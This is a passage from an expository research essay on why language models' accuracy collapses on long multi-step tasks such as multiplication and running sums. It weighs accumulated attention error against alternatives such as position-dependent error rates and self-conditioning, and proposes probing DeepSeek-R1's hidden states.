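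Two of the tasks that Raju and Netrapalli used, multiplication and choosing non-adjacent list entries, come from Dziri and colleagues. Newer models with a chain of thought complete dozens of dependent steps before accuracy drops, so a general inability to combine steps can't explain their errors. A chain of thought also removes the theoretical limits that apply when a transformer of fixed depth must answer at once. But accumulated attention error doesn't obviously explain why GPT-3 failed abruptly on problem sizes it wasn't trained on. Dziri and colleagues may have been right about how GPT-3 learned to multiply, even if their conclusion doesn't extend to later models.

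### Other causes of the same curve

A good fit to accuracy doesn't show that attention is the cause, because other mechanisms also produce a plateau followed by a steep fall. Suppose mistakes at different steps are independent, but their probability grows in proportion to the step's position. Accuracy is then e^(−kc²). If k is chosen so that accuracy is 63% at c = 100, it is 89% at c = 50 and 16% at c = 200. These values are much closer to those of the threshold model with q = 2 than the values from a constant error rate are.

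*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives direct evidence that the error rate per step rises. Models were given a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, they were given one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

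The researchers then edited the conversation history to set the share of mistakes in the model's earlier answers. Even when the history had no mistakes, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning is unlikely to explain the curves that Raju and Netrapalli found. They count an answer as wrong after a single mistake, so any mistakes that it causes later don't affect the result. Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier mistakes did not affect models with a chain of thought. The decline that occurs even when the history contains no mistakes is a more serious alternative explanation. Attention error could cause this decline, but so could any other process that becomes less reliable as the text gets longer, including the general blurring of attention.

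Accuracy also doesn't determine the absolute size of an internal error, because the formula depends only on the ratio σ/τ. Large errors with a high threshold give the same curve as small errors with a low one. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* notes the same limitation for counting, where accuracy determines the noise only relative to the distance between the representations of neighbouring counts.

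Raju and Netrapalli did not measure any hidden states. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so researchers could check whether its attention to irrelevant tokens grows with task length and predicts where mistakes occur. They could also use probes to look for cases where the hidden state encodes the right digit but the model writes a different one. Such cases would count against an explanation based on attention alone.

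In this theory, more precise arithmetic would not remove the error, because the error vector comes from a difference between two sets of weights and would exist even without rounding. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 made a reasoning model's score repeatable but did not raise it.
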